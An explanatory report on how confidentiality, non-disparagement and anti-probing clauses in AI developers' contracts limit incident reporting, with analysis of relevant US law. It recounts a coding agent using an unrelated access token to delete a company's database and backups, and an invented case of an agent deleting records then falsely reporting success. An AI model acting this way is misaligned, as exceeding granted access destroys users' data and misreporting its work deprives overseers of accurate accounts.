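# Confidentiality clauses in AI contracts and their conflict with incident reporting and independent scrutiny

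## Who signs these clauses and where a safety report can go

A confidentiality clause is a contract term that forbids someone to pass on specified information, whether favourable or not. AI developers put such clauses into their agreements with customers, testers, staff and the organisations that examine their products, often next to terms that limit what the same people may publish, criticise or investigate. Confidentiality is routine in the software business, but in AI it conflicts with developers' need to hear about critical faults from people who see their systems at work, many of whom have signed such terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the channels through which people report these faults, points out that developers cannot find every critical fault in a general-purpose system by themselves.

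An AI system's output is whatever it produces in response to a user's input. A chatbot's output is text or a picture, while an AI agent, which operates software tools on a person's behalf, can also send a message or delete a file. An incident report is an account of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, sent to the system's developer, an authority or a public database. Longpre and colleagues distinguish an incident, which has already happened, from a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to one. Their broadest term, "flaw", covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

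Developers have reasons for secrecy besides embarrassment, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A tester who learns how to get past a safety filter holds knowledge that would help an attacker. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and architecture, which competitors would like to know. The paper also lists reputational damage from worrying behaviour becoming public. This is a weaker reason for silence, because the damage grows with the seriousness of what the public would learn. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by outside testers are unlikely and that technical and legal safeguards, including non-disclosure agreements, can probably contain the risk.

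Someone who signs a confidentiality clause may still be free to report some things. The law protects some reports, called protected disclosures, from contractual penalty or retaliation. A contract can also contain a carve-out, a stated exception to one of its restrictions, for instance for safety reports. Someone who cannot tell whether either applies may keep quiet to be safe. When people withhold lawful speech for fear of a penalty, even an unenforceable one, lawyers call this a chilling effect.

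### Five kinds of signatory

Consumers accept form contracts, whose standard terms they have no real chance to negotiate. They see only what they typed and what the product returned. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, and note that a released product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, while query limits can prevent statistically meaningful tests. So a consumer can usually describe a single failure but can seldom tell how often it happens.

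A business customer connects the AI system to its own records and sees the consequences there. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, could reconstruct how it happened. In his account, quoted in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. Crane also knew that the rental firms had lost reservations and could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. A developer looking only at its own model's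 activity would have missed most of this.

Preview testers use a product before its general release, under extra conditions known as preview terms. Some are companies trying out a new tool, and others are researchers. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, for example, invited researchers to apply for access to the company's next frontier models, the most capable it builds. A preview tester may see behaviour that nobody else outside the developer has seen. The developer may fix it before launch, which is a reason to delay a warning, but a warning is also most useful before launch.

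An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that is not employed by the developer but tests its systems under an access agreement. Evaluators can see much more than customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early checkpoints (versions of a model from before its release), models with some safeguards removed and, in several cases, the chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). A deeper level, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, lets an evaluator read some of the model's internal signals. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals and the ability to retrain the model.

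Short testing periods limit what any of this reveals, though. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the same source. The widest arrangement so far dates from October 2026. Six employees of the nonprofit METR received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

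Employees see the most inside information. Depending on the job, this can include training data, internal test results, the state of the safeguards and the arguments about whether a model is ready for release. They also have the most to lose, since part of their pay often comes as shares. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements centred on equity clawback, which is a company's power to cancel or take back shares or similar units that a worker has already earned.

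### Four restraints that are easily confused

People often use "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) for any contract that keeps someone quiet. Such contracts differ in what they forbid, and an exception to one restriction may not apply to the others.

A confidentiality clause, in the strict sense, is a duty to keep information secret. It covers information that is not already public, and a favourable disclosure can breach it as easily as a critical one. For example, a hospital testing an unreleased transcription tool is not allowed to tell a neighbouring hospital how many errors the tool made, even if it made none.

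A non-disparagement clause, or ban on criticism, forbids unfavourable statements whether or not they reveal anything secret, so it can cover facts that anyone could check. For example, it could stop a former engineer from writing that her old employer's public chatbot gives bad medical advice, although every user can see it doing so. Her statement would reveal no trade secret, so the usual defence of confidentiality would not apply.

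If a contract requires approval before publication, a testing firm may publish a finding that a model helps users write malicious software only after the developer approves the text. Whether this approval is a formality or a veto depends on the grounds on which the developer can refuse and how long it can take to respond, because a finding published months after launch is much less useful. OpenAI defends its own review of evaluators' publications as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The confidentiality check protects secrets, but the accuracy check gives OpenAI a say in whether evaluators' findings about its own models are correct.

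A ban on probing the system applies earlier than the other three, before there is anything to report. Under such a ban, a subscriber may not feed a chatbot trick questions to find out whether its safety filter fails, but she may still talk about anything she discovers by accident. The usual proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

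*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm must occur and be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. A ban on probing takes effect at the first filter, at least for flaws that only deliberate testing reveals. Confidentiality clauses, bans on criticism and approval requirements take effect at the fourth. An event that is filtered out at either stage never enters the database, so nobody can measure the effect of these clauses by counting database entries.

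### Four places to send a report

A person with something to report can go to the developer, a regulator, a public incident database, or a journalist or open forum. These are poor substitutes for one another. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and found that nine allowed public disclosure but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Anonymity matters to anyone who fears breaching a contract. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the researchers the team spoke to did not know the channels existed.

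Of the possible recipients of a report, only the developer can repair the system itself. The developer can also find out what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who sends OpenAI a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the activity logs and metadata. Telling a developer about its own product also does not normally betray that developer's secrets. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. While reports stay inside a company, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the company to account.

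A regulator can receive confidential information without publishing it, and can compare reports about several companies. Where the law gives it the power, it can also demand records and order changes. California has set up a confidential reporting channel under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Members of the public as well as developers can report what the act calls critical safety incidents through a portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. State authorities may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

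The public sees much less. According to CalMatters (2025), the act exempts the reports from public-records requests, and even the copies that reach lawmakers may lack whatever a company calls a trade secret. CalMatters notes that from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary, which will not reveal the models involved. A user may also struggle to complete an official form. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the European Commission's form as asking for the product's EU database ID, its serial or batch number and its software version. The form leaves the definitive explanation of the cause to a later report.

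A public incident database lets people find an event years later, alongside similar events at other companies. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, invites anyone to submit an event, even if they are unsure it qualifies. But its method works poorly for someone bound by a confidentiality clause. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near-harm without judging every claim. Editors prefer court filings, regulators' notices and independent reporting. They rank first-hand social media posts last, and accept one when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

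The database credits 934 report contributions to "Anonymous", but this option hides only who submitted a source, and the source must still be public. Atherton and McGregor also normally exclude model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use, which rules out much of what preview testers and evaluators see. AIAAIC, which runs a second collection called the AIAAIC Repository, promises to handle submissions in strict confidence but asks for a real name, according to its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*.

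Journalists and open forums reach people who are deciding whether to use a product, and can do so the same day. Crane described the PocketOS deletion on X the day after it happened and named all three products involved. Unlike a forum post, a journalist can check the facts, ask the company for its side and possibly keep a source's name out of print. A published story can also become the source that an incident database needs. But nobody can take publicity back, and news of an unrepaired flaw reaches attackers too. Longpre and colleagues complain that people post many jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They blame this partly on the difficulty of finding the proper channel.

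Recipients do not by default forward reports to one another, so a person who wants all four to know has to contact each separately. Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a reporter fill in one form and send it to chosen developers, agencies and databases, or download it. This saves the reporter work but does not change what their contract permits.

### The clerk and the deleted records

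In this invented example, a clerk works for an insurance broker that is trying out an AI agent before its general release. Her manager accepted the developer's preview terms on the firm's behalf, and the clerk has never read them. Her own employment contract requires her to keep the broker's business confidential.

She instructs the agent to merge duplicate client records. The agent deletes 300 records, 40 of which had no duplicate, and then displays a message saying that the merge succeeded and no data was lost. The clerk discovers the deletion the next day, when a client calls about a policy and the clerk cannot find it. The broker restores 29 of the 40 from a backup but cannot recover the other 11. Nobody is injured. The clerk has screenshots of her instruction and the agent's message, and a log that lists the deletions with the clients' names. She does not know whether other testers have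 had the same problem or whether the developer knows about it.

She wants to send the log to the developer and ask for a fix before the agent goes on sale. She also wants to tell a regulator that the agent reported success after destroying data, submit the incident to the AI Incident Database, and show the screenshots to a journalist who covers office software. So far she has told only her manager.

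## What the contracts of AI companies say

Businesses that buy access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models accept an ordinary commercial confidentiality clause. Neither company's standard terms contain an outright ban on publishing what a model produces. Google Cloud does ban this for some preview products. A few definitions and exceptions, which the companies often revise, determine what a customer may report.

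OpenAI has replaced its business terms at least twice since 2023. The OpenAI Services Agreement replaced the *Business Terms* (2023) on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's community forum. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' terms, dates the current edition to 1 January 2026. Its *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes a sentence on ownership of output from that edition that is unchanged from May 2025. OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, which the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats the May 2025 confidentiality duties word for word. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, is undated.

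### What a business customer must keep secret

OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 defines confidential information as business, technical or financial information that one party discloses to the other, if the discloser labels it confidential or the recipient should have "reasonably understood" it to be confidential in the circumstances. Anthropic's contract uses nearly the same test. Both contracts impose the duty of confidentiality on both parties, so the developer also may not pass on a customer's confidential information.

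Information labelled confidential is clearly covered, but customers have to guess what else is "reasonably understood" to be confidential. If a support engineer sends a customer an unlabelled email saying that a fault affects every account on the same plan, a cautious lawyer would treat that information as secret because the developer has not announced the fault. A customer that has just lost data might see it as an ordinary fact about a product it pays for. The phrase "reasonably understood" has been in OpenAI's terms since at least November 2023. Anthropic also specifies that neither party counts as the drafter of its terms. Courts often read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, and Anthropic's clause is an attempt to avoid that rule.

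Both companies exclude some information from the duty of confidentiality. A recipient may pass on what becomes public through no fault of its own, what it properly gets from someone else and what it develops independently. OpenAI also excludes what the recipient already knew. Neither company makes an exclusion for information that reveals a danger. If a developer's engineer tells a customer in confidence that an agent sometimes deletes files, the customer may not warn other firms merely because the warning would protect them. A customer that discovered the deletions itself is much better placed to warn them, because the developer never disclosed the problem to it.

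The exception for disclosure "required by law" applies only when the law compels a customer to disclose something, for instance when a court orders it to produce documents. It does not cover voluntary reports. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents through its portal but does not require them to, so a customer could not use this exception to send the state a developer's confidential email. The contract does not determine whether a statute protects such a report anyway.

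Even when the law compels a customer to disclose confidential information, the customer usually has to tell the developer. OpenAI expects the customer to make reasonable efforts to notify it beforehand, where the law permits. Anthropic asks for prompt notice, unless the law expressly prohibits it, and for full cooperation with its efforts to "prevent or narrow the scope of disclosure". So a hospital that a regulator orders to hand over a confidential technical explanation might have to help Anthropic resist the order. Notice serves a legitimate purpose by letting the developer ask for its trade secrets to stay sealed. But the developer also learns who is giving material to the authorities, possibly before an investigation has properly begun.

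The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records from federal agencies. Under OpenAI's 2026 federal agreement, an agency may not release the company's confidential information in response to such a request until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to review it and object.

Anthropic can also ask a customer to destroy confidential material. The customer may keep copies that it needs to comply with the law, and copies in automated backups, but these stay confidential. After an incident, the material Anthropic wants destroyed could include the developer's explanation of the fault. Anthropic lets customers share confidential information with advisers who need it and accept the same secrecy, so a customer that is unsure what it may keep or report can take advice.

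The contracts differ on the consequences of breaching confidentiality. OpenAI's customers agree in advance that a leak would cause "substantial harm" that money alone cannot repair, which makes it easier for OpenAI to seek an injunction, a court order to stop. After a breach, OpenAI can also claim for indirect losses such as lost profits. Damages are normally capped at twelve months' payments, but the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could try to argue that a deliberate leak is wilful misconduct. Anthropic's contract applies both the cap and a ban on claims for indirect losses to breaches of confidentiality, though Anthropic may also seek an injunction.

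For a business that depends on one of these models, losing access could be worse than paying damages. OpenAI can suspend a customer that violates the agreement. Anthropic can end the contract for convenience on 30 days' notice, without having to prove a breach.

The duty of confidentiality may outlast the contract. Anthropic keeps its confidentiality section in force after termination, and so does OpenAI in the federal version of its agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement omits that section from the list of those that survive termination, but it preserves obligations that have already accrued. A former customer therefore could not safely assume that the omission had freed it to speak.

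### What customers may publish, and where doubt remains

Neither agreement expressly gives customers the right to publish output, but that right follows from other clauses. Both companies assign output to the customer, to the extent the law permits. Both also let customers build the models into products whose users see the output, and customers could not sell those products if they had a general duty to keep output secret.

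Anthropic classes inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic must keep them secret. OpenAI's definition of confidential information also includes inputs and outputs but does not specify whose information they are. Because OpenAI sends output to the customer, a very literal reader could call OpenAI the discloser and the customer the recipient. Customers would then need OpenAI's permission to show anyone output they own, so this reading is unlikely to be right, but a small firm without a lawyer may not want to risk sharing its output.

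Output can also contain information the developer considers secret. For example, a user might coax a chatbot into printing the developer's hidden instructions. The customer owns this text to the extent that the developer has rights to transfer, but it is also technical information that the customer might reasonably be expected to keep confidential. Because OpenAI bans attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, a customer that went looking for the instructions would be in a weaker position than one that received them unasked.

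A customer may publish its own complaint to a developer but needs to be careful with the reply, which may contain confidential information. The rules are stricter for an audit of how OpenAI handles personal data. A customer may carry out such an audit at its own expense, but under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* the results are OpenAI's confidential information, so OpenAI controls the findings. This rule concerns data protection rather than the behaviour of models.

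A customer's duty to keep an unreleased feature confidential depends largely on whether the developer has announced it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* both have sections on beta and preview services that disclaim responsibility for faults. Anthropic also limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is less. Neither section adds a duty of secrecy, so a customer in an open preview can treat output much like output from a finished product. In a closed preview, even the feature's existence may be confidential, because the customer should realise that outsiders are not supposed to know about it.

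The publicity clause in OpenAI's agreement may restrict incident reports more than the confidentiality section does. Neither party may make any public statement about its relationship with the other, or about the agreement, without written permission each time. A customer could post a faulty answer, but an account that begins "We have used ChatGPT Enterprise since March" arguably announces the relationship. If so, the clause would cover a post like Jer Crane's about the PocketOS deletion if an OpenAI customer wrote it about OpenAI. The clause may be meant only for business announcements, since it sits beside a rule on logos and marketing materials, but its wording is not limited to them.

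Anthropic has no such ban. It may name its customers publicly unless they opt out, and it asks them to consider in good faith requests for quotes about why they use its services.

Large customers can negotiate most of these terms. A signed order form takes priority over OpenAI's standard text, so a bank or government department may have agreed to looser or tighter confidentiality terms that outsiders never see. Anthropic says that customers who buy its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms must also follow the platform's policies and agreements, so their duties can differ from those of customers who buy the same model directly.

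### Google Cloud's ban on disclosing output

Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, unless Google permits it in writing, a customer may use a preview product only for evaluation and testing and may not disclose generated output to a third party. Google can give this permission in the product's documentation or an order form, so a customer does not always have to ask. The terms have no exception for regulators, incident databases or safety researchers, and the ban on disclosure covers dangerous output as well as harmless output.

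The ban's wording covers output rather than every fact about the product. A tester may not forward a transcript in which a preview model recommends a lethal dose of a medicine. It is less clear whether she may write "the model recommended a lethal dose", since a paraphrase passes on the substance. A count, such as "it failed 12 of 100 dosage questions", fits the ban's wording less closely. The reports she can make most safely are also the hardest for others to check. Google's general terms for products not yet in general release also apply.

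Google has narrowed its ban on disclosure and commercial use in less than a year. Google Cloud's terms of 18 September 2025 exempted no products. On 18 November, Google Cloud added the restriction to evaluation and testing. By 22 April 2026, it had exempted 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for customers who used them through its developer interface. An undated version that was online in July 2026 lists 15 exempt models, adding AlphaGenome (a genetics model), WeatherNext (a weather model) and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1.

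The same July version exempts "Paid Generative AI Preview Products" as a class, which may matter more than the three extra names. Customers who pay for a preview on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, can apparently show its output to anyone. The ban still covers products that customers reach in other ways and free previews that are not on the list.

Google does not explain these exemptions in the terms, but the reason appears to be commercial, because each one lifts the ban on commercial use together with the ban on disclosure. A company cannot sell an application built on a preview model if its users are not allowed to see the answers. Safety reporting also benefits, though probably as a side effect. Testers of free, unlisted previews are still as restricted in showing output as they were in September 2025.

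The rules also changed for Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes ideas for scientific research. From November 2025, researchers needed Google's prior written agreement to publish work based on Co-Scientist, though an email was enough, and they had to cite Google's original paper. A laboratory that tested Co-Scientist's suggestions and found them all useless would have needed Google's agreement before publishing that result. Google Cloud kept this rule in April 2026, but by July it had removed the rule and exempted Co-Scientist from the ban on disclosing output.

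This exemption probably covers most researchers, but it applies to use with the Agent Platform, and Google's terms also mention Co-Scientist users who work through the interface of a different product, Gemini Enterprise. If the exemption does not cover them, the general ban applies and they need written permission to show any output.

Of these three companies, only Google uses its general preview terms to forbid customers from disclosing output, and it has been exempting more and more products from this ban. Three companies are too few to show what is usual across the industry. Closed tests are especially hard to count, because a developer can choose to show the terms only to the people it invites. Anthropic, for example, may attach extra conditions to programmes that give selected customers access to particular models or capabilities. Applicants see any such conditions before they get access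 and must accept them to take part.

### Limits on probing, recording and benchmarking

Consumers have separate contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, apply to individuals who use ChatGPT and the company's other consumer services. The terms ban reverse engineering and bypassing safety measures.

ChatGPT users are generally free to share its output, but OpenAI's service terms forbid them from distributing its spoken output as a standalone audio recording and do not assign them rights in it. The rule seems meant to stop people from using ChatGPT as a free source of voice-overs. It could also prevent someone from posting a recording of the chatbot encouraging a distressed user to harm himself. That person could publish a transcript instead, but a transcript loses the tone of voice and is easier to fake.

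OpenAI has tightened its limits on probing by business customers. Its *Business Terms* of November 2023 banned reverse engineering, including attacks meant to copy a model, but did not specifically ban bypassing safety measures. By May 2025 OpenAI had added bans on circumventing rate limits and on bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's main terms forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate its services, or to support anyone else who tries. A separate policy covers other questions of acceptable use.

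A customer may have good reason to break such a rule. For example, a hospital that offers patients a chatbot might want its staff to test whether a suicidal patient could get around the chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI's restrictions contain no exception for good-faith tests, so the hospital should get permission first. Otherwise it risks suspension and claims for indirect losses.

The May 2025 agreement contains one safety exception, which only OpenAI can use. Inputs and outputs that violate the restrictions count as "Abusive Customer Content". If OpenAI suspends or terminates the customer's access, it may share information about this content where reasonably necessary to protect its services or any third party from harm. The customer has no right to share OpenAI's confidential information for the same purpose, though such a right would not be difficult to draft because it could use the same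 test.

Companies that ban customers from probing their systems for flaws can exempt people they choose. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws to it, and in a red-teaming programme it recruits people to attack its system before hostile users do. Because participants need the company's permission, it can require them to keep their findings secret. A participant may then be forbidden to describe a flaw that an ordinary customer who found it by accident might be free to discuss.

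Software companies, notably makers of database software, have also used benchmark clauses, which forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. Neither OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 nor Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* contains one, although OpenAI incorporates a separate policy on sharing and publication. Google's preview ban has nearly the same effect for products that are not exempt. Under it, a research team might get away with publishing a score, but it could not release the answers behind the score or send them to outside graders. Rate limits are a milder obstacle. A benchmark may need thousands of answers, and a customer that evades the limit to collect them breaks OpenAI's terms even if it publishes nothing.

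### Why companies want secrecy

The companies do not explain their secrecy rules in the contracts. The most familiar justification is protecting trade secrets. A developer has an obvious interest in hiding a model's architecture, training methods and safeguard design, and a customer or tester may learn something about all of these. Some outputs can be sensitive too, such as the word probabilities that Charnock and colleagues discuss. The argument is much weaker for ordinary answers from a product on general sale, because a competitor can see such answers by buying a subscription.

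Confidentiality also protects customers. A law firm or hospital would be unlikely to send client files or medical notes to a developer that was free to publish them. Any exception for safety reports has to preserve this protection, because the evidence of an AI failure often includes private records.

Previews raise a different concern, because a developer may change a model several times before release, and a report about a fault it repaired last week could mislead buyers. Developers might also show early versions to fewer people if every mistake were made public. These are good reasons to delay publication until the fault is fixed or the product is released, but they do not justify permanent secrecy, and Google's ban on disclosing preview output has no stated end date. The reasons are also weaker once customers pay for a preview and rely on it, because an unfinished product can do real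 damage. Google evidently does not think every preview needs secrecy, since it lets customers disclose the output of 15 unreleased models.

The danger from attackers is a stronger reason for confidentiality, but it covers less information. It justifies withholding the exact wording of a working jailbreak until the developer has had time to respond, but not hiding the fault from a regulator or concealing its existence from other customers. Attackers gain little from learning that an agent has deleted a company's database, while other customers can respond by checking their backups.

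### How three texts apply to the clerk

The clerk at the insurance broker has a log of the deletions, as well as screenshots that show the agent's false message that it had succeeded. Suppose the developer has publicly announced the agent, and the broker lets her send the evidence with the clients' names removed. The table shows what the broker could do under each developer's terms, leaving aside any law that overrides them.

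| Recipient | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic | Google Cloud (preview that is not exempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since Google is not a third party |
| A regulator, voluntarily | Probably allowed | Allowed | Needs written permission for the screenshot of the agent's message; a description in her own words is a grey area |
| An incident database or a journalist | Output probably allowed; identifying the broker as a customer may need written permission | Allowed | Same as for a regulator |

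The log is a harder case under Google's terms. If the broker's own database recorded the deletions, the log is the broker's record and probably not generated output. If the agent wrote the log, the ban probably applies. The clerk may not know which program produced it.

The rights in the table belong to the clerk's employer, the broker, so she has less freedom than the table suggests. The broker owns the output, and if she reports the incident without its consent, she could breach her employment contract even where the developer's terms allow the report. The broker may hesitate to consent because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms make it responsible for its employees' breaches of confidentiality, and because it may not want its clients to read about lost policies.

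With consent, her best first step is to write to the developer, which all three texts allow, and she should keep copies of what she sends. The developer might reply that several other testers have lost records in the same way, which is what she and a regulator would most want to know. But under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms, that reply is probably confidential. If so, she could still send the regulator her own evidence, but the contract would bar her from adding that other firms had the same problem.

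## What the law allows a clause to forbid

A confidentiality clause in a signed contract can have no legal force. Some statutes void the clause, while others only give the person who broke it a defence or let a regulator fine the company that used it. No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom protects every safety report. Protection depends on who makes the report, what it reveals and who receives it. For example, a person who is protected when writing to a regulator may lose that protection by sending the same page to a newspaper.

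The US constitution gives limited help to someone who wants to break a confidentiality clause, because the First Amendment restrains the government and these clauses are private promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not stop a man from suing newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. Judges can refuse to enforce a promise that harms the public, such as a promise to hide a crime, but that defence is uncertain. Someone who has promised a developer secrecy is much safer if a statute or regulation protects the disclosure.

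### Customers who review a product

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gives American customers their clearest right to criticise what they buy. It voids any term in a form contract that restricts or penalises a customer's review of the seller's goods, services or conduct. The definition of a review, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, includes performance assessments and "other similar analysis", in words or pictures, and does not depend on the audience. That definition would cover a subscriber's annotated screenshots of a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, whether she posted them online or sent them to an official.

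A company breaks the law just by offering such a contract. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can take action against it. The act doesn't give customers a right to sue, but a customer facing a claim for breach can argue that the term was void from the start.

The act protects only an "individual" who is a party to the contract, and US courts normally read that word as a human being rather than a company. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot therefore cannot rely on the act, and neither can its nurses, who did not sign the contract. The act also excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, which rules out a developer's staff and probably most paid outside evaluators. Finally, the company must have used the contract in selling or leasing something, and it is debatable whether the terms of a free chatbot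 meet that test.

For testers, the most important limit is the exception for confidential information. A form contract may still forbid customers to disclose trade secrets, or commercial or financial information "obtained from a person and considered privileged or confidential". The Freedom of Information Act uses almost the same words. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential under that act at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. If courts read the review act similarly, a developer could argue that an unreleased model's behaviour is confidential simply because the developer has kept the model private. But the exception permits a term only "to the extent" that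 the term protects such information, so a ban on all reviews of a released product would still be invalid.

The act may do little against Google Cloud's ban on disclosing preview output. The ban now seems to apply mostly to free previews, for which a customer would have the most trouble showing that Google was selling anything. Google could also argue that the output of an unreleased model is confidential. An individual programmer with her own account has an argument against the ban, but she could easily lose.

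A company may also forbid reviews that contain another person's personal information, are clearly false or misleading, or include "potentially damaging computer code". An unredacted log of a firm's clients would fall under the first exception. A developer might try to apply the exception for code to a working jailbreak, though most jailbreaks are ordinary sentences rather than code. The act protects the review but not the testing behind it, so a developer can probably still ban probing and suspend a subscriber for attacking a safeguard, even though she may describe how it failed.

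New York had reached a similar result for software 13 years before the act, on narrower grounds. Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on its disks and website forbidding customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its permission. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued. According to Tech Insider's *N.Y. accuses software maker of censorship*, he alleged that the company had used the clause to press the magazine *Network World* to retract a negative review of the company's Gauntlet firewall. Kent Roberts, the company's general counsel, replied that some reviewers compared an old version of its software with a competitor's current one. AI developers could make the same argument about reviews of preview versions.

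In January 2003 Justice Marilyn Shafer permanently barred Network Associates from using the wording, according to CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban*. Commentators disagree about her reasons. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) reports that she found the restrictions unenforceable because the notice was separate from the licence agreement. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* says the ruling does not explain why the clause was unenforceable. On its reading, the wording was deceptive because it suggested that "rules and regulations" outside the contract also banned unauthorised reviews.

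On either account, a company could avoid the ruling by putting a plainly worded ban in the contract itself, as Google does. The ruling also does not bind other judges, because the New York Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision a novel one and a warning to software vendors. A business customer, which cannot use the 2016 act, could still cite the case against a gag whose wording misleads people about their rights.

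### Reports to the SEC

Rule 21F-17, issued in 2011 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, protects customers as well as employees. Its current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, with an exception for some communications between lawyers and clients.

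In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million under this rule over agreements its clients had signed. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign them when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements required clients to keep the settlement, the facts behind it and all information about the account secret. Clients could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact it on their own initiative. PLANADVISER's *SEC Imposes $18M Fine on JP Morgan for Whistleblower Violations* puts the number of clients at 362. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

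Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024) explains that the agreements did not explicitly allow clients to approach the SEC themselves. The brokerage had reported several of the disputes to FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, but the SEC decided that this did not make up for the wording. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms have a similar gap, since their exception for legally required disclosure does not cover voluntary reports. The SEC might be more lenient about an ordinary supply contract than about a settlement with someone who has complained, though the rule does not distinguish between them.

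At least one court has agreed that the rule protects people who are not employees. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee* (2021), the SEC alleged that a company planning a sports memorabilia auction website had returned money to unhappy investors only if they promised not to contact regulators. When some answered an SEC subpoena, the company sued them for breach. The company argued that Congress had meant to protect only employees, but the judge disagreed because the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted To Employee Whistleblowers* (2021). The SEC has since settled with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers over client agreements, though a commentator in the National Law Review questioned whether its authority extends to any "person".

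The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had signed away any right to a whistleblower award. The company had dropped the term before SEC staff contacted it, and the SEC did not need to show that the term had deterred anyone. But Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out that the SEC has settled all such actions. No court has yet decided whether the wording the SEC objects to impedes whistleblowers, and a company that went to court might win a narrower reading of the rule.

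The rule covers only possible securities violations, and most AI failures are not securities violations. If a developer tells investors that its agent never destroys data while its own tests show otherwise, a customer with evidence may take it to the SEC even if her contract forbids it. A customer who knows only that the agent deletes files cannot rely on the rule. A 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements cited this rule.

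### People who disclose a trade secret

A developer can sue under trade-secret law as well as for breach of contract, but it would first have to show that the information is a trade secret. In both the US and the EU, this means the information has commercial value because it is secret and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method would probably qualify, but a chatbot's false answer to a paying customer probably would not. Internal records of a model's failures might qualify, since competitors could learn from them.

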